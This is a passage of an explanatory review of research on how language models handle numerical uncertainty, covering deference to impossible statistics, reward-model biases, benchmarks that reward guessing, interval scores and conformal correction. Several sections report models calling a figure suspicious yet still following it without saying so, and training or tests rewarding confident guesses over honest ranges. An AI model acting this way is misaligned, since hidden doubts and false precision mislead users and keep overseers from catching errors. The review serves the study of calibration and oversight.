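| Claude Opus 4.5 | 18% | 68% | 67% | 50% | 28% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 19% | 72% | 64% | 42% | 19% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 7% | 40% | 39% | 52% | 38% |
| Qwen3 32B | 0% | 24% | 24% | 48% | 36% |
| OLMo 3.1 32B Think | 4% | 71% | 65% | 81% | 70% |
| GPT-5.4 | 17% | 58% | 48% | 54% | 26% |

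Much of the analyst's influence came from simply describing a method. Pradhan and Goley report that adding impossible statistics to that description increased the analyst's influence about 74% as much as adding valid ones. Combined with the averages in the table, this implies that the description alone moved models roughly 39% of the way, compared with 11% for a figure with no details. Valid statistics added about 16 points to that, and impossible ones about 12. Technical jargon from the wrong kind of analysis gave the analyst little more influence than a figure with no details.

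The researchers also asked the models which source they would rely on most, without asking for an estimate. The models chose the analyst with impossible statistics 76–100% of the time, compared with 7–36% for the analyst who gave no details, so they weren't just copying a conspicuous number.

### Where the models did discount the statistics

The averages hide large differences between topics. Pradhan and Goley argue that a rational reader should give impossible statistics no more credit than no statistics. On retention, three models came very close to this standard. With a valid range, the analyst accounted for 72% of all the sources' influence on Opus, 66% on Sonnet and 62% on GPT-5.4. With the impossible range, these shares fell to 60%, 44% and 46%, almost exactly what the analyst had with a method and no statistics. (These shares also include chats in which other sources agreed with the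 analyst.)

In the disease chats, by contrast, the impossible correlation gave the analyst more influence than the valid one on all six models, although five of them identified the flaw at least 75% of the time when they reviewed the claim alone. This is the strongest evidence that models fail to discount errors they can recognize. The advertising result is weaker evidence, because no model identified that flaw more than 23% of the time, even when reviewing the claim alone.

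The retention chats are also a rare test of how the width of a range affects AI readers. The impossible range was 100 times narrower than the valid one, but it gave the analyst less influence on every model, so narrowness alone did not increase the analyst's influence. Adding an ordinary range to the description of a method did increase it, much as adding a range to a best guess did in Gaertig and Simmons's forecasting studies.

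### Noticing a flaw and following the source anyway

When the models reviewed the retention claim by itself, they identified the impossible range at least 95% of the time. They also criticized every valid claim under the same instructions, so the researchers counted only reviews that named the specific flaw.

In the group chats, the models rarely raised the problem. Pradhan and Goley used another AI model to classify the written reasoning of the five models that showed their reasoning. On retention, Opus questioned the impossible statistic in 15% of cases and still endorsed the analyst in 65% of those. Sonnet questioned it in 29% of cases and endorsed the analyst in 48% of those, and Haiku questioned it in 24% and endorsed the analyst in 77% of those. On the other two topics, no model questioned the statistic more than about 6% of the time.

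In one example, Sonnet called the range of 48.97–49.03% suspicious but still gave the analyst's figure significant weight. It estimated 52–55%, although the other sources averaged about 82%. Someone who saw only the estimate would not know that the model had called the range suspicious.

These rates are rough. One of the researchers classified 100 samples by hand and found questioning in 24 of them. The AI classifier found it in 21, but only 13 samples were in both groups.

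Pradhan and Goley also tried to make the models more careful. A general instruction to evaluate the sources critically had almost no effect. The checklist in the table told models to check, among other things, whether a range was plausible for its sample size. Several models also gave valid statistics less weight, so the researchers conclude that such instructions produce blanket skepticism.

That conclusion seems too pessimistic. The checklist widened the gap between the influence of valid and impossible statistics for all six models. For GPT-5.4, the influence of impossible statistics fell from 48% to 26%, while that of valid ones fell only from 58% to 54%. A simpler instruction to check that the numbers were consistent cut Opus's movement from 67% to 43% for impossible statistics and from 68% to 63% for valid ones. The checklist was a generous test because its writers knew which kinds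 of errors to list, but it shows that models can apply some of their statistical knowledge in a group chat when told what to look for.

### Whether people would do better

Pradhan and Goley say that recognizably impossible precision stops persuading people but still persuades language models, but their study had no human participants. They cite Jerez-Fernandez and colleagues, whose pricing game used plausible figures such as $63, so it can't show how people respond to impossible ones.

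The claim may be true of people who notice the problem, as Zhang and Schwarz's account of exact digits implies. But readers can't see what is wrong with 48.97–49.03% unless they know how the margin of error depends on sample size, and many reviewers don't. In Gaertig and Simmons's Study 12, people readily followed advice with overprecise 95% ranges. Pradhan and Goley themselves cite research in which meaningless equations made studies look better to non-experts. A fair comparison would give people the same chats and separate those who could spot the flaw when shown it in isolation from those who couldn't.

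### How a small preference can become a strong habit

If overseers favor exact answers, training could pass that preference on to new models. In preference training, raters compare pairs of answers to the same question. A reward model learns to predict their choices by scoring each answer, and the developer trains the AI model to produce answers that score well. The raters can be humans or AI judges, and either can reward exactness, as buyers did in the market for advice.

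Reward models commonly use the Bradley–Terry formula, which Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, give in this form:

chance of preferring answer A to answer B = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(score of B − score of A))

Suppose raters compare "3,172" with "between 2,650 and 3,700" for the electric-car question, and 60% choose the exact figure. The odds in its favor are 60 to 40, or 1.5, so according to the formula its score is higher than the range's by ln 1.5, or about 0.41.

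Developers usually add a penalty for departing from the original model, so that training doesn't distort it too much. With this penalty, the best strategy for the model is to multiply its original odds of giving the exact answer by:

e^(score gap ÷ penalty weight)

If the penalty weight is 0.1, the odds rise by a factor of 1.5¹⁰, or about 58. A model that originally chose the exact figure over the range 10% of the time would choose it 86% of the time. With a penalty weight of 1, it would choose it 14% of the time.

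With a weak penalty, training can thus turn raters' mild preference for exact figures into a near-certain habit in the model. If 60% of raters preferred the range instead, the odds of the exact figure would fall by a factor of 58. The disagreement between experiments on people therefore matters, because even a small preference could have a large effect in either direction. The factor of 58 is only an illustration, because real training may stop well before this optimum and reward models also respond to other features of an answer.

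Preference training also doesn't seem to have caused the failure in the group chats. Pradhan and Goley tested OLMo 3 at four stages of training. After learning from example answers, but before preference training, it moved only 2 percentage points further toward valid statistics than toward impossible ones. The difference was still 2 points after preference training and reached 6 after later reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers. The researchers suggest that models get little practice at rejecting bad statistics because published statistics are nearly always consistent.

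### What raters and reward models do with doubt

*The Polite Liar* (DeVilling, 2025), a philosophical paper, argues that preference training teaches models to sound as if they know, because raters reward confident, polished answers and penalize admissions of ignorance. The paper contains no measurements of its own. Other researchers have measured parts of this process, but mostly with verbal hedges, and few have varied the number of digits or the width of ranges.

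In *Fool Me, Fool Me*, Bar-Or Nirman, Weizman and Azaria (2024) showed people pairs of ChatGPT answers about recent events and told them that one answer admitted not knowing and the other was false. In one experiment, people preferred the false answer in 247 of 355 choices, or about 70%. They did so in 68% of choices in another experiment, where they then had to judge whether a sentence from their chosen answer was true.

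These numbers may be unreliable. The paper's breakdown of the first experiment by gender lists the 247 choices as being for the admission of ignorance, so one of its two accounts must have the labels reversed. The second experiment doesn't have this problem, but its results varied implausibly with education. People with bachelor's degrees chose the falsehood 76% of the time, compared with 16% of those with graduate degrees and 10% of those with only a high school education, though the last two groups were very small. Participants also commented that admitting ignorance made them trust ChatGPT more, so it isn't clear what they meant by preferring the other answer.

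In another pair of experiments, the same researchers offered people a plain answer or a version that marked which statements were true and which false. People chose the plain version 60% of the time, but only 51% when they had to check a sentence afterwards. Some said the plain version looked neater. Raters who only choose the answer they like may therefore be less interested in warnings than reviewers who have to find errors.

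The evidence on reward models is more consistent. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) tested five of them by adding "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" to some answers. A sensible reward model would prefer correct answers without the hedge and wrong answers with it, but all five preferred wrong answers without it. When only the correct answer was hedged, their accuracy at choosing it fell by 22.6% on average.

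Confidence figures can have a similar effect. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) describes a study by Leng and colleagues in which reward models scored otherwise identical answers higher when a higher confidence figure followed them. Scoring answers this way is close to rewarding overprecision.

Fein and colleagues greatly reduced the bias against hedging by identifying a pattern in each reward model's internal activity that distinguished hedged answers from direct ones, and removing it before the model gave its score. The corrected models tended to prefer a direct answer when they had ranked the unhedged answers correctly, and a hedged one when they had ranked them wrongly. Their average accuracy on a general test stayed at 70.1%, so the bias can be reduced without making reward models worse at recognizing good answers overall.

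### Evidence against a general taste for precision

Reward models can score expressions of doubt lower and still favor vague claims. Bharadwaj and colleagues wrote specific and vague answers to 100 questions, mostly about research on language technology. In their example, a specific answer explains that exercise reduces visceral fat, which lowers the risk of diabetes, while a vague one lists benefits such as better health and well-being. Four reward models and three AI judges all favored vague answers more than people did, on average. The reward models disagreed with the majority of human raters on more than half of the answer pairs.

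The vague answers made broad claims without expressing doubt. "Exercise supports health," for example, commits the speaker to very little. Bharadwaj and colleagues suggest that raters may penalize vague statements less because they are harder to prove false. If so, preference training could produce confident generalities instead of false precision. The answers were explanations, though, and raters might judge answers differently when the question asks for a number.

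Training on an AI judge's ratings can also make a model hedge more. *Reducing Hallucinations in Multimodal LLMs with Modality-Aware Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) compares LLaVA-1.5-7B, a model that answers questions about images, before and after such training. Across three tests, phrases such as "appears to be" became 2.1 times as common and "seems to be" 4.1 times as common. The judge's preferences evidently carried over to the trained model, but here they made its answers less assertive. More hedging doesn't necessarily mean better calibration, since a model could add "appears to be" to every sentence.

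Hedges in current models give reviewers only limited help. *Wrong with Confidence* (2026) reports that the models it tested hedged 25% of their wrong answers and 11% of their right ones. Hedged answers were wrong 64% of the time and unhedged ones 40%. A reviewer who checked only hedged answers would therefore check about 17% of all answers and find a quarter of the errors. We would expect this pattern if training discouraged doubt, but a model might also leave out a hedge because it can't tell that it is wrong.

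### Tests that reward guessing

Models can learn to guess even if raters don't prefer confident answers. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) points out that many tests give one point for a correct answer and zero for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". Under this rule, a guess with any chance of being right scores better on average than declining to answer. Of ten popular benchmarks the paper examined, nine gave no credit for "I don't know" and the other gave partial credit at most.

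The rule can reward false precision in particular. Kalai and colleagues give the example of answering "September 30" instead of "Sometime in autumn" when asked for a date. In the electric-car question, the exact figure of 3,172 has about a 1 in 800 chance of being right, given the survey's margin of error. A test that accepted only the exact count would still give "3,172" a higher expected score than "I don't know", and it would give no credit for the range the survey supports.

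Kalai and colleagues propose stating a confidence target, t, in each test and subtracting t ÷ (1 − t) points for a wrong answer. With a target of 90%, the penalty is nine points, so guessing raises the expected score only if the chance of being right is above 90%. On the electric-car question, answering "3,172" would lose almost nine points on average, so a model would score higher by declining.

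This affects whether a model should answer, but not how precise its answer should be. If the test accepted any range that contained the truth, a model could earn full marks with "between 0 and 15,860". If it accepted only the exact count, the best response would be "I don't know", even though the survey supports a useful estimate. A test that accepts ranges must also penalize wide ones, as the interval score does.

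### Rewarding calibrated confidence

Developers can also reward a model for stating its confidence accurately. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, trained a model to give both an answer and the probability that it was correct, using this reward:

reward = correctness − (stated probability − correctness)²

Correctness is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The squared term is the Brier score. Suppose a model's best answer has a 60% chance of being right. If the model states 60% confidence, its average reward is 0.36. If it states 100% for the same answer, its average reward is 0.20. The model therefore does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right and reporting its confidence honestly. Unlike a confidence target, this reward doesn't encourage the model to decline to answer when it is unsure, because even a weak guess earns a positive reward on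 average if the model reports low confidence in it.

Damani and colleagues trained versions of Qwen2.5-7B on 20,000 questions, some of which lacked the evidence needed to answer them. With an ordinary reward for correctness, the model got 63.0% of test questions right, and its stated confidence differed from its success rate by 37 percentage points on average. With the calibration reward, accuracy was 62.1% and the gap fell to 3 points.

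The improvement was smaller on six other sets of questions, which were unfamiliar to the model. Training for correctness alone widened the average calibration gap on these sets from 40 points to 46, while training with the calibration reward narrowed it to 21. Even with the calibration reward, a reviewer who took the model's confidence at face value would often be misled.

*RL-ARC* (2026) extends the method to the confidence a model expresses during its reasoning, and *Reaching Beyond the Mode* (2026) applies calibration rewards to models trained to consider several possible answers. Developers may also be able to correct overconfidence after training. In *Wired for Overconfidence* (Zhao, He and colleagues, 2026), adjusting a few internal components of a small Qwen model reduced its calibration error on one set of questions from 49 to 11 percentage points. The experiment didn't test whether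 preference training had caused the overconfidence.

A calibration reward needs correct answers, so it can't simply replace raters on questions that have no known answer. The model also has to show its confidence to users. DeVilling describes a model that assigns 70% confidence to each of 50 answers and gets 35 right, but phrases every one as "The answer is X". The model is perfectly calibrated, but its users can't tell which answers to check.

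## Two benchmarks that score a model's ranges

Tests that accept ranges can use the interval score, which penalizes a range for its width and much more for missing the correct answer. The benchmarks FermiEval and QuantSightBench use this score to grade language models. The overseer in these tests is a program that has all the correct answers, so it can also measure coverage.

### How the interval score works

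For a range with a stated confidence of 1 − α, the formula is:

interval score = width + (2 ÷ α) × distance by which the range misses the truth

Lower scores are better. The distance is zero if the range contains the truth, and otherwise it is the gap between the truth and the nearest bound. For a 90% range, α is 0.1, so each unit of distance adds 20 times as much to the score as a unit of width. The multiple is 40 for a 95% range and 200 for a 99% range.

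With these multipliers, a model does best by giving its honest range. Suppose it is choosing the lower bound of a 90% range for the number of electric-car households. Raising the bound by one household always reduces the width penalty by one point, but it adds a 20-point penalty if the true number is below the bound. Raising it therefore helps only while the chance that the true number is below the bound is under 5%. The model does best by leaving a 5% chance below its lower bound and, by the same argument, a 5% chance above its upper bound, which gives an honest 90% range.

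The town's survey of 400 households supports a 90% range from 2,650 to about 3,700. If the uncertainty follows a bell curve, this range would score about 1,310 on average. A range half as wide would average about 1,990, and one twice as wide about 2,090. The exact figure of 3,172, treated as a 90% range with no width, would average about 5,060.

The interval score can also rank the two ranges for the UN question, but only after someone states a confidence level. The range 140–150 is 10 wide and misses the true figure of 159 by 9, while 50–300 is 250 wide and contains it.

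| Stated confidence | Score of 140–150 | Score of 50–300 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 46 | 250 |
| 90% | 190 | 250 |
| 95% | 370 | 250 |
| 99% | 1,810 | 250 |

The two ranges score equally at 92.5% confidence. The narrow range, which misses the true value, scores better at lower confidence levels, and the wide range, which contains it, scores better at higher ones. We can't say which estimate is better unless the confidence level is stated. The respondents who chose 140–150 were right if they took the answers as 80% ranges and wrong if they took them as 99% ranges.

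A score can also rank a narrow range that misses above a wider one in a single case without encouraging overprecision. At the 90% level, the interval score ranks 140–150 above 50–300, but a source still gets its best average score by giving honest 90% ranges. By contrast, if the readers in Yaniv and Foster's model preferred 140–150, they would on average prefer an overprecise source.

### FermiEval: asking for more confidence changes little

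Epstein, Winnicki and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Overconfident*, built FermiEval from Science Olympiad questions that call for rough estimates, such as how many pounds of ants there are on Earth. Each reference answer is a power of ten. For the ants it is 10¹¹, and a model might give a range of 10⁹ to 10¹². The main tests used small, inexpensive models, including GPT-4o-mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku, and limited each response to 256 tokens, or roughly 200 words.

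On average, the models' 99% ranges contained the true value about 65% of the time. Asking for a higher confidence level made almost no difference to this rate. GPT-4o-mini's 90% ranges contained the true value 63% of the time, its 95% ranges 59% and its 99% ranges 64%.

Some of the misses may be errors in the answer key. One sample question asks how many pennies it would take to cover Pennsylvania, and the reference answer is 10¹³. But the state has an area of about 119,000 square kilometres and a penny is 19 millimetres across, so the number is about 3 × 10¹⁴. A correct answer of "between 10¹⁴ and 10¹⁵" would be marked wrong. It is hard to know how common such errors are, though a suitably wide 99% range would often include the reference answer even if it were off by a power of ten.

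Epstein and colleagues also tried to measure GPT-4o-mini's uncertainty without asking it for a range. They looked at the probabilities it assigned to different powers of ten as the start of its answer, and added up the highest ones until the total reached the requested confidence. Coverage rose to 85%, 89% and 90% at the three levels, so the model's internal probabilities contained information about its uncertainty that its stated ranges did not. The interval score improved at the 95% and 99% levels but worsened from 27.9 to 33.3 at the 90% level, which a developer who looked only at coverage would have missed.

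Epstein and colleagues explain the flat coverage with a hypothesis they call the perception tunnel. They propose that a model has a reasonable overall probability distribution over possible answers, but that each response is based on only part of that distribution, as if it were the whole. If that part contains 65% of the probability, coverage can't exceed 65% at any requested level. A request for a 90% range produces one that covers 90% of 65%, or about 59%, and a request for a 99% range produces one that covers about 64%.

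If the hypothesis is true, someone who wants a 90% range could get one by asking the model the same question many times. The lower end would be the value that only 5% of the model's lower bounds fall below, and the upper end would be the value that only 5% of its upper bounds exceed. Epstein and colleagues prove that, with enough repetitions, this recovers the range that reflects the model's overall picture, whatever the size of the slice. The proof assumes that the slice falls at random within that picture. Repetition also won't correct errors in the picture itself, such as a mistake about ants that appears in every slice.

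Another, more ordinary explanation for the flat coverage is that the model may ignore the confidence level and give its usual range, much as Yaniv and Foster's students gave "95%" ranges no wider than casual ones. Asking the same question repeatedly could help distinguish the two explanations, because the model's ranges should shift between attempts if it is in a perception tunnel, but could stay the same if it simply has a habit of giving narrow ranges.

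### QuantSightBench: better coverage on forecasts

*QuantSightBench* (Qin and Andriushchenko, 2026) tested more capable models, 11 in all, on 1,000 questions drawn from the news, such as the size of the world's silver supply deficit in 2025. Each model had to answer with a 90% range. The questions had resolution dates from September 2025 to January 2026, and in the main test the models could search about 320,000 articles published between January and August 2025.

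None of the models reached 90% coverage. Gemini 3.1 Pro came closest at 79.1%, followed by Grok 4 at 76.4% and GPT-5.4 at 75.3%. DeepSeek v3.2 was lowest at 61.5%. With 1,000 questions, the margin of error is about 3 percentage points, which is too small to explain even the best model's shortfall but could explain the order of Grok 4 and GPT-5.4.

Some questions were not true forecasts. Of three examples in the paper, one asks for the death toll of the Air India crash of June 2025, and another asks how much yearly climate finance developed countries have agreed to provide by 2035. Both figures were public before September 2025, so a model could probably have found them by searching. Coverage on questions whose answers were still unknown may therefore be lower than the headline figures.

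The benchmark applies the interval score to logarithms. Otherwise, a question about millions of people would count far more than one about percentages. On a logarithmic scale only ratios matter, so a range of 2 to 4 gets the same penalty for width as a range of 2 million to 4 million. Using logarithms would barely affect the UN question, moving the tie from 92.5% confidence to about 93.2%.

These scores show that many misses were large. GPT-5.4 averaged 7.32. If the top of its ranges was typically twice the bottom, then when it missed, the correct answer was beyond the nearest bound by an average factor of nearly four. A few answers in the wrong units, such as thousands instead of millions, could account for much of this.

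The models also ranked differently on coverage than on score. GPT-5.1 had slightly lower coverage than GPT-5.4 (74.6%) but a better score. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had 68.0% coverage and a fairly poor score. Qin and Andriushchenko attribute this combination to ranges that were wide and still missed the correct answer.

Models did worst on large numbers. When the true value was between 1 and 10, most models had coverage above 80%, but when it was above 100,000, most were below 65% and several were below 50%. The score was also worse for values below 1 than for values between 1 and 10. Qin and Andriushchenko suggest that proportions are harder for models to estimate, but the score's use of logarithms may contribute. If the true rate is 0.1%, a forecast of 0.2–0.5% misses by only a tenth of a percentage point, but on the log scale it misses by a factor of two.

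More reasoning improved coverage for some models. In a test where the models received background information instead of a search tool, Claude Opus 4.5's coverage rose from 65.4% at low reasoning effort to 72.6% at high effort. Sonnet 4.5 gained about 3 points and Gemini 3 Pro about 2. GPT-5.1's coverage varied between 76.0% and 78.4% with no steady trend.

Stating a confidence level helped more consistently. When the prompt didn't name one, GPT-5.4's coverage fell from 75.3% to 68.2% and its score worsened from 7.32 to 11.44. Claude Opus 4.6 showed a similar drop. Most people who ask a chatbot for an estimate don't name a confidence level, so the ranges they get may be even narrower than those in the benchmark. The models also widened their ranges when asked for 95% confidence instead of 80%, though not by enough. This suggests that the flat coverage seen in FermiEval doesn't occur in all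 models.

For every model, wider ranges tended to come with larger errors, as they did for Yaniv and Foster's students, so width could help a reviewer decide which answers to check. But the benchmark divides both the width and the error by the true value, which can create part of the relationship on its own, because both ratios become large when the true value is unexpectedly small.

Qin and Andriushchenko suggest using their version of the interval score as a reward in training. It would teach a model how precise its numerical answers should be, which a reward for stating an accurate probability that an exact answer is right would not do. In the electric-car case, a model would lose points for answering either "3,172" or "between 0 and 15,860".

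### Later models, and a task they do well

*CausalDS* (Leban, Saarinen and Sun, 2026) tested 12 models as data analysts, including the more recent GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1. The models received a story and a dataset, wrote code, and estimated quantities such as the effect of irrigation on soil erosion. The researchers had generated the data, so they knew the true effects.

The models' 95% ranges contained the truth only 39% of the time. GPT-6 Astra, the best overall on the more realistic of the two exams, reached 46%. So greater capability has not eliminated overprecision, although the task was quite different from QuantSightBench's.

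In most of the misses, the model's estimate was good but its range was too narrow. The best guess was within about 25% of the true value in 72% of the misses, and half of these ranges would have needed to be at least 2.7 times as wide to include the true value. The model's ranges included the true value 79% of the time when the data were clean and 29% of the time when the measurements were noisiest.

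The models usually calculated their ranges with standard statistical formulas. These formulas typically show how much an estimate would vary with a different sample, but not with a different method of analysis. In one task, the true effect was 0.42, and Claude Opus 4.8 estimated 0.41, 0.20 and 0.82 in three attempts because it chose a different method each time. A range from any one of these methods would leave out most of the uncertainty. An overseer could check the arithmetic, find no mistake, and therefore approve an overprecise answer.

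But models aren't overprecise at everything. *Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?* (2026) asked six models to predict the results of economics research and to give 80% ranges. Wider ranges generally went with larger errors, and five of the models had coverage between 74.7% and 82.9%, which is statistically consistent with good calibration. The sixth, GPT-5.1, had coverage of 65.3%, although it had been one of the best-calibrated models on QuantSightBench. A model's calibration on one kind of question is evidently a poor guide to its calibration on another.

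### Why coverage varies so much

Two studies from early 2026 found far lower coverage than QuantSightBench did. *Bayesian Elicitation with LLMs* (Hobor, Brcic and colleagues, 2026) asked 11 models for 400 population statistics, such as the percentage of Germans who are extremely high in conscientiousness. The models' 95% ranges contained the true value 9% to 44% of the time, depending on the model and its reasoning effort.

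*Algorithmic Blindness in Large Language Models* (Venkatesh, Kurapath and Melkote, 2026) tested how well eight models could predict the performance of four algorithms at recovering cause-and-effect relationships from 13 datasets. On average, the models' ranges contained the actual result 15.9% of the time. The best model, Claude Opus 4.6, reached 39.4%, while ranges drawn at random reached 36.5%.

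| Study | What models estimated | Confidence requested | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epstein and colleagues | Orders of magnitude | 99% | About 65% on average |
| Qin and Andriushchenko | Figures in the news | 90% | 61.5–79.1% |
| *Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?* | Results of economics research | 80% | 65.3–82.9% |
| Leban and colleagues | Effects in generated data | 95% | 39% on average |
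| Hobor and colleagues | Population statistics | 95% | 9–44% |
| Venkatesh and colleagues | Performance of algorithms | Stated in one of three prompts | 5.8–39.4% |

The choice of models explains only part of this. Claude Opus 4.5 had a coverage of about 43% when asked for 95% ranges in the study by Hobor and colleagues, and between 65% and 73% when asked for 90% ranges on QuantSightBench's questions with background information. It did much worse on Hobor's population statistics even though that task called for wider ranges.

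One likely reason is that the models knew less about those statistics. Hobor and colleagues calculated them from raw data and chose figures that don't appear in published sources, so the models had to estimate them without a search tool. *OpenEstimate* (Renda, Ross and colleagues, 2025), a related benchmark, found that the knowledge behind a model's estimate was about as informative as five samples from the underlying data. If 40% of a population has some trait, a sample of five people would give a 95% margin of error of about 43 percentage points. A range wide enough to reflect so little knowledge would be nearly useless, and models may avoid giving one for the same reason people do.

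The models' estimates were also biased. On health questions, their median answer was 18%, while the median true value was 40%. More reasoning made their ranges wider but didn't significantly improve coverage. Reasoning may have helped more on QuantSightBench because the models there had background information to work with. In a small experiment, giving some of the models web search made their results worse overall. Perhaps they found figures for similar groups instead, since the exact statistics hadn't been published.

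The wording of the questions may have contributed too. Hobor and colleagues asked for "a 95% confidence interval" around a percentage. A model could read this as a request for the survey's margin of error (about 3 percentage points for 1,000 respondents) rather than its own uncertainty about a survey it can't see. QuantSightBench avoided this ambiguity by asking for a prediction interval for a specific outcome.

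In the study of algorithms, the coverage figure has no clear target, because the researchers averaged the ranges from three prompts and only one of them specified a level, asking for ranges that would capture 95% of typical outcomes. They also report that the models' ranges were 8 to 27 times wider than the true confidence intervals, but this doesn't necessarily mean the ranges were too wide. If those intervals describe the average of 100 runs, a range that correctly captured 95% of individual runs would be about 10 times as wide as they are.

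The comparison with random ranges is weaker evidence against the models than it seems, because random ranges often contain the truth just by being wide. The range between two random points on a scale covers a third of the scale on average and has a 50% chance of containing a value at the middle. The interval score would penalize that width. Still, most of the models missed so often that they clearly could predict little about how the algorithms would perform, and their ranges should have been wider to reflect that.

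Refusals also complicate comparisons between models. At its lowest reasoning setting, DeepSeek's reasoning model gave a usable answer to only 11% of the population questions because it usually ran out of space before finishing. Its median error on those was 6%, compared with about 24% when it answered everything. A model can therefore look more accurate if it leaves hard questions unanswered, whether it declines them or runs out of space.

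### Widening ranges by past misses

Conformal adjustment corrects ranges that are too narrow by widening them according to how far the model's earlier ranges missed the true values. It doesn't require access to the model's internals or assume that errors follow a bell curve.

Suppose a model has already given 90% ranges for electric-car households in nine towns, and vehicle registrations have since revealed the true numbers. Four ranges contained the truth, with 20, 80, 150 and 200 households to spare. The other five missed by 40, 90, 150, 260 and 400 households. The procedure puts these nine results in order, from the range with the most to spare to the worst miss, and picks one by its position:

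position = (number of past cases + 1) × desired confidence, rounded up

For 90% confidence, this gives 10 × 0.9 = 9, so the correction is the ninth result, a miss of 400. If the model gives 2,900–3,450 for a tenth town, the adjusted range is 2,500–3,850.

This works because, if all ten towns are alike, the tenth is equally likely to rank anywhere among them. It has a one in ten chance of being the worst, so adding 400 households to each end has at least a 90% chance of being enough.

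But with so few cases, one large miss can make every later range useless. If the ninth town's range had missed by 6,000 instead of 400, even because of a typing error, the adjusted range for the tenth town would run from below zero to 9,450 households. With 19 past cases, the correction for 90% confidence would be the second-largest miss, so a single freak result would no longer determine it.

Higher confidence levels require more cases. Hobor and colleagues had about 30 past cases for each combination of model, reasoning effort and dataset. At 95% confidence, the formula gives the largest of the 30 misses. They recommend at least 15 cases, but the 95% guarantee needs at least 19, because with fewer the formula gives a position past the end of the list of misses.

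Their version of the method divides each error by the width of the range, much like Yaniv and Foster's normalized error. The correction therefore widens wide ranges by more, which makes sense when those ranges tend to miss by more. After adjustment, coverage came close to 95% for most groups. By their formula, the ranges had to become roughly 4 to 10 times as wide. Hobor and colleagues say two to five times, but a correction of 2 puts the bounds two full widths on either side of the estimate, which makes the new range four times as wide as the original. For comparison, Yaniv and Foster's typical student would have needed ranges 17 times as wide for 95% coverage.

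In FermiEval, conformal adjustment brought coverage close to the requested level and lowered the average interval score by 25% for 90% ranges, 28% for 95% ranges and 59% for 99% ranges. The paper's abstract gives 54% for the 99% ranges, which matches the result for GPT-4o-mini alone. The score improved most at 99% because it penalizes misses most heavily at that level, and the models had barely widened their ranges for it.

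Even so, the adjusted 99% ranges may not have been very informative. Their average score was about 119. If the scores are in powers of ten, like the answers, a range of 10⁻²⁰ to 10⁴⁰ for every question would score only 60 for width, plus penalties for the few answers outside it.

The guarantee also depends on the past cases being like the new ones. Corrections learned from small towns might not work for a large city, and corrections learned from one version of a model might not work for the next. *TEMPER* (2026), which describes a time-series forecasting system, shows that the correction can fail in practice. The system's original 90% ranges covered 54.2% of outcomes in a final test. Adding a fixed conformal correction for each forecast horizon produced the widest ranges of any method tested, but they covered only 83.3% of outcomes. Doubling the original ranges gave 91.7% coverage and the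 best interval score. However, the test seems to have had only 24 forecasts, so this doesn't show that doubling is generally better.

Software can also apply the rule incorrectly. *A level is not a rank* (2026) examined 10 libraries and compared results from some of them with those from the correct position in the list. In one setting, sktime's ranges covered 9 fewer series out of 250 than they should have, and in another, darts's ranges covered 14 fewer.

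Even when everything works, the guarantee holds only on average over possible sets of past cases, so one set might give a correction that is too small. With nine cases and a 90% target, there is a one in ten chance that the adjusted ranges will contain the truth less than about 77% of the time in the long run.

An overall coverage figure also averages over easy and hard questions. *Quantifying the added value of human forecaster discussions for tropical cyclone intensity* (2026) used a different calibration method but illustrates the problem. Its 90% ranges for storms' wind speeds had an overall coverage of 91.7%. However, coverage was below 90% for rapidly intensifying storms, for which forecasters most need a reliable range, and the ranges missed the largest changes in Hurricane Otis.

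Finally, someone has to know the outcomes of the past cases. A company that uses a model for the same kind of forecast every week can record the outcomes and use them to correct the model's ranges. A person who asks a chatbot one question on an unfamiliar subject has no such record, and would need a check that doesn't depend on known answers.

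## Ways of presenting an answer: which help a reviewer catch errors

A reviewer who can't look up the truth has only the answer and whatever the developer shows beside it. In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) tested whether such additions help people tell right answers from wrong ones.

### Five ways to show an exam answer

The task used mathematics, physics and chemistry problems from the entrance exam for the Indian Institutes of Technology. The participants were high school graduates, who knew enough to follow an explanation but usually not enough to solve the problem. Each person judged whether the language model DeepSeek R1 had answered each of eight problems correctly. Half the answers were correct. Participants earned $3, plus 25 cents for each correct judgment.

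Palod and colleagues randomly assigned about 25 people to each of five formats:

- the answer alone
- the answer with the model's reasoning trace, the text it generated while working on the problem
- the answer with a short summary of that trace
- the answer with an argument that it was correct, which another model wrote afterwards
- the answer with arguments both for and against it

The misjudgment rate is the share of wrong answers that people accepted, and the false trust rate is the share of accepted answers that were wrong.

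| Format | Right answers accepted | Misjudgment rate | False trust rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer alone | 60.4% | 54.2% | 47.3% |
| Reasoning trace | 75.0% | 54.0% | 41.9% |
| Summary of trace | 66.0% | 51.0% | 43.6% |
| Argument for | 74.0% | 58.0% | 43.9% |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% | 40.9% |

The false trust rate depends on how often the AI is wrong. Here half the answers were wrong, so someone who accepted answers at random would have had a rate of 50%. If only one answer in ten were wrong, the same reviewers would have rates of about 9% with the answer alone and 7% with arguments for and against it.

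The format with arguments for and against had the lowest rates on both measures. People were no warier with it than with the answer alone, accepting 110 of 192 answers in each format. Of the 110 accepted answers, 65 were right and 45 wrong with arguments for and against, compared with 58 right and 52 wrong with the answer alone.

### How much the experiment can show

A difference of seven wrong answers could easily be due to chance. The 95% confidence interval for the misjudgment rate runs from 37% to 57% with arguments for and against, and from 44% to 64% with the answer alone. The intervals for false trust overlap about as much (32–50% and 38–57%). Reliably detecting a difference of this size in the misjudgment rate would take about 180 people per format.

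The difference between the one-sided argument and both sides is larger. In a regression, the odds of accepting a wrong answer were 1.7 times as high with the one-sided argument as with both sides (p = 0.017). But simply comparing the counts, 58 of 100 with the one-sided argument and 45 of 96 with both sides, gives a p-value of about 0.12, and the paper's interval for the effect size includes zero. The regression also gives less uncertainty than a calculation that treats every response as independent, which is odd because several responses from one person usually provide less information than the same number from different people.

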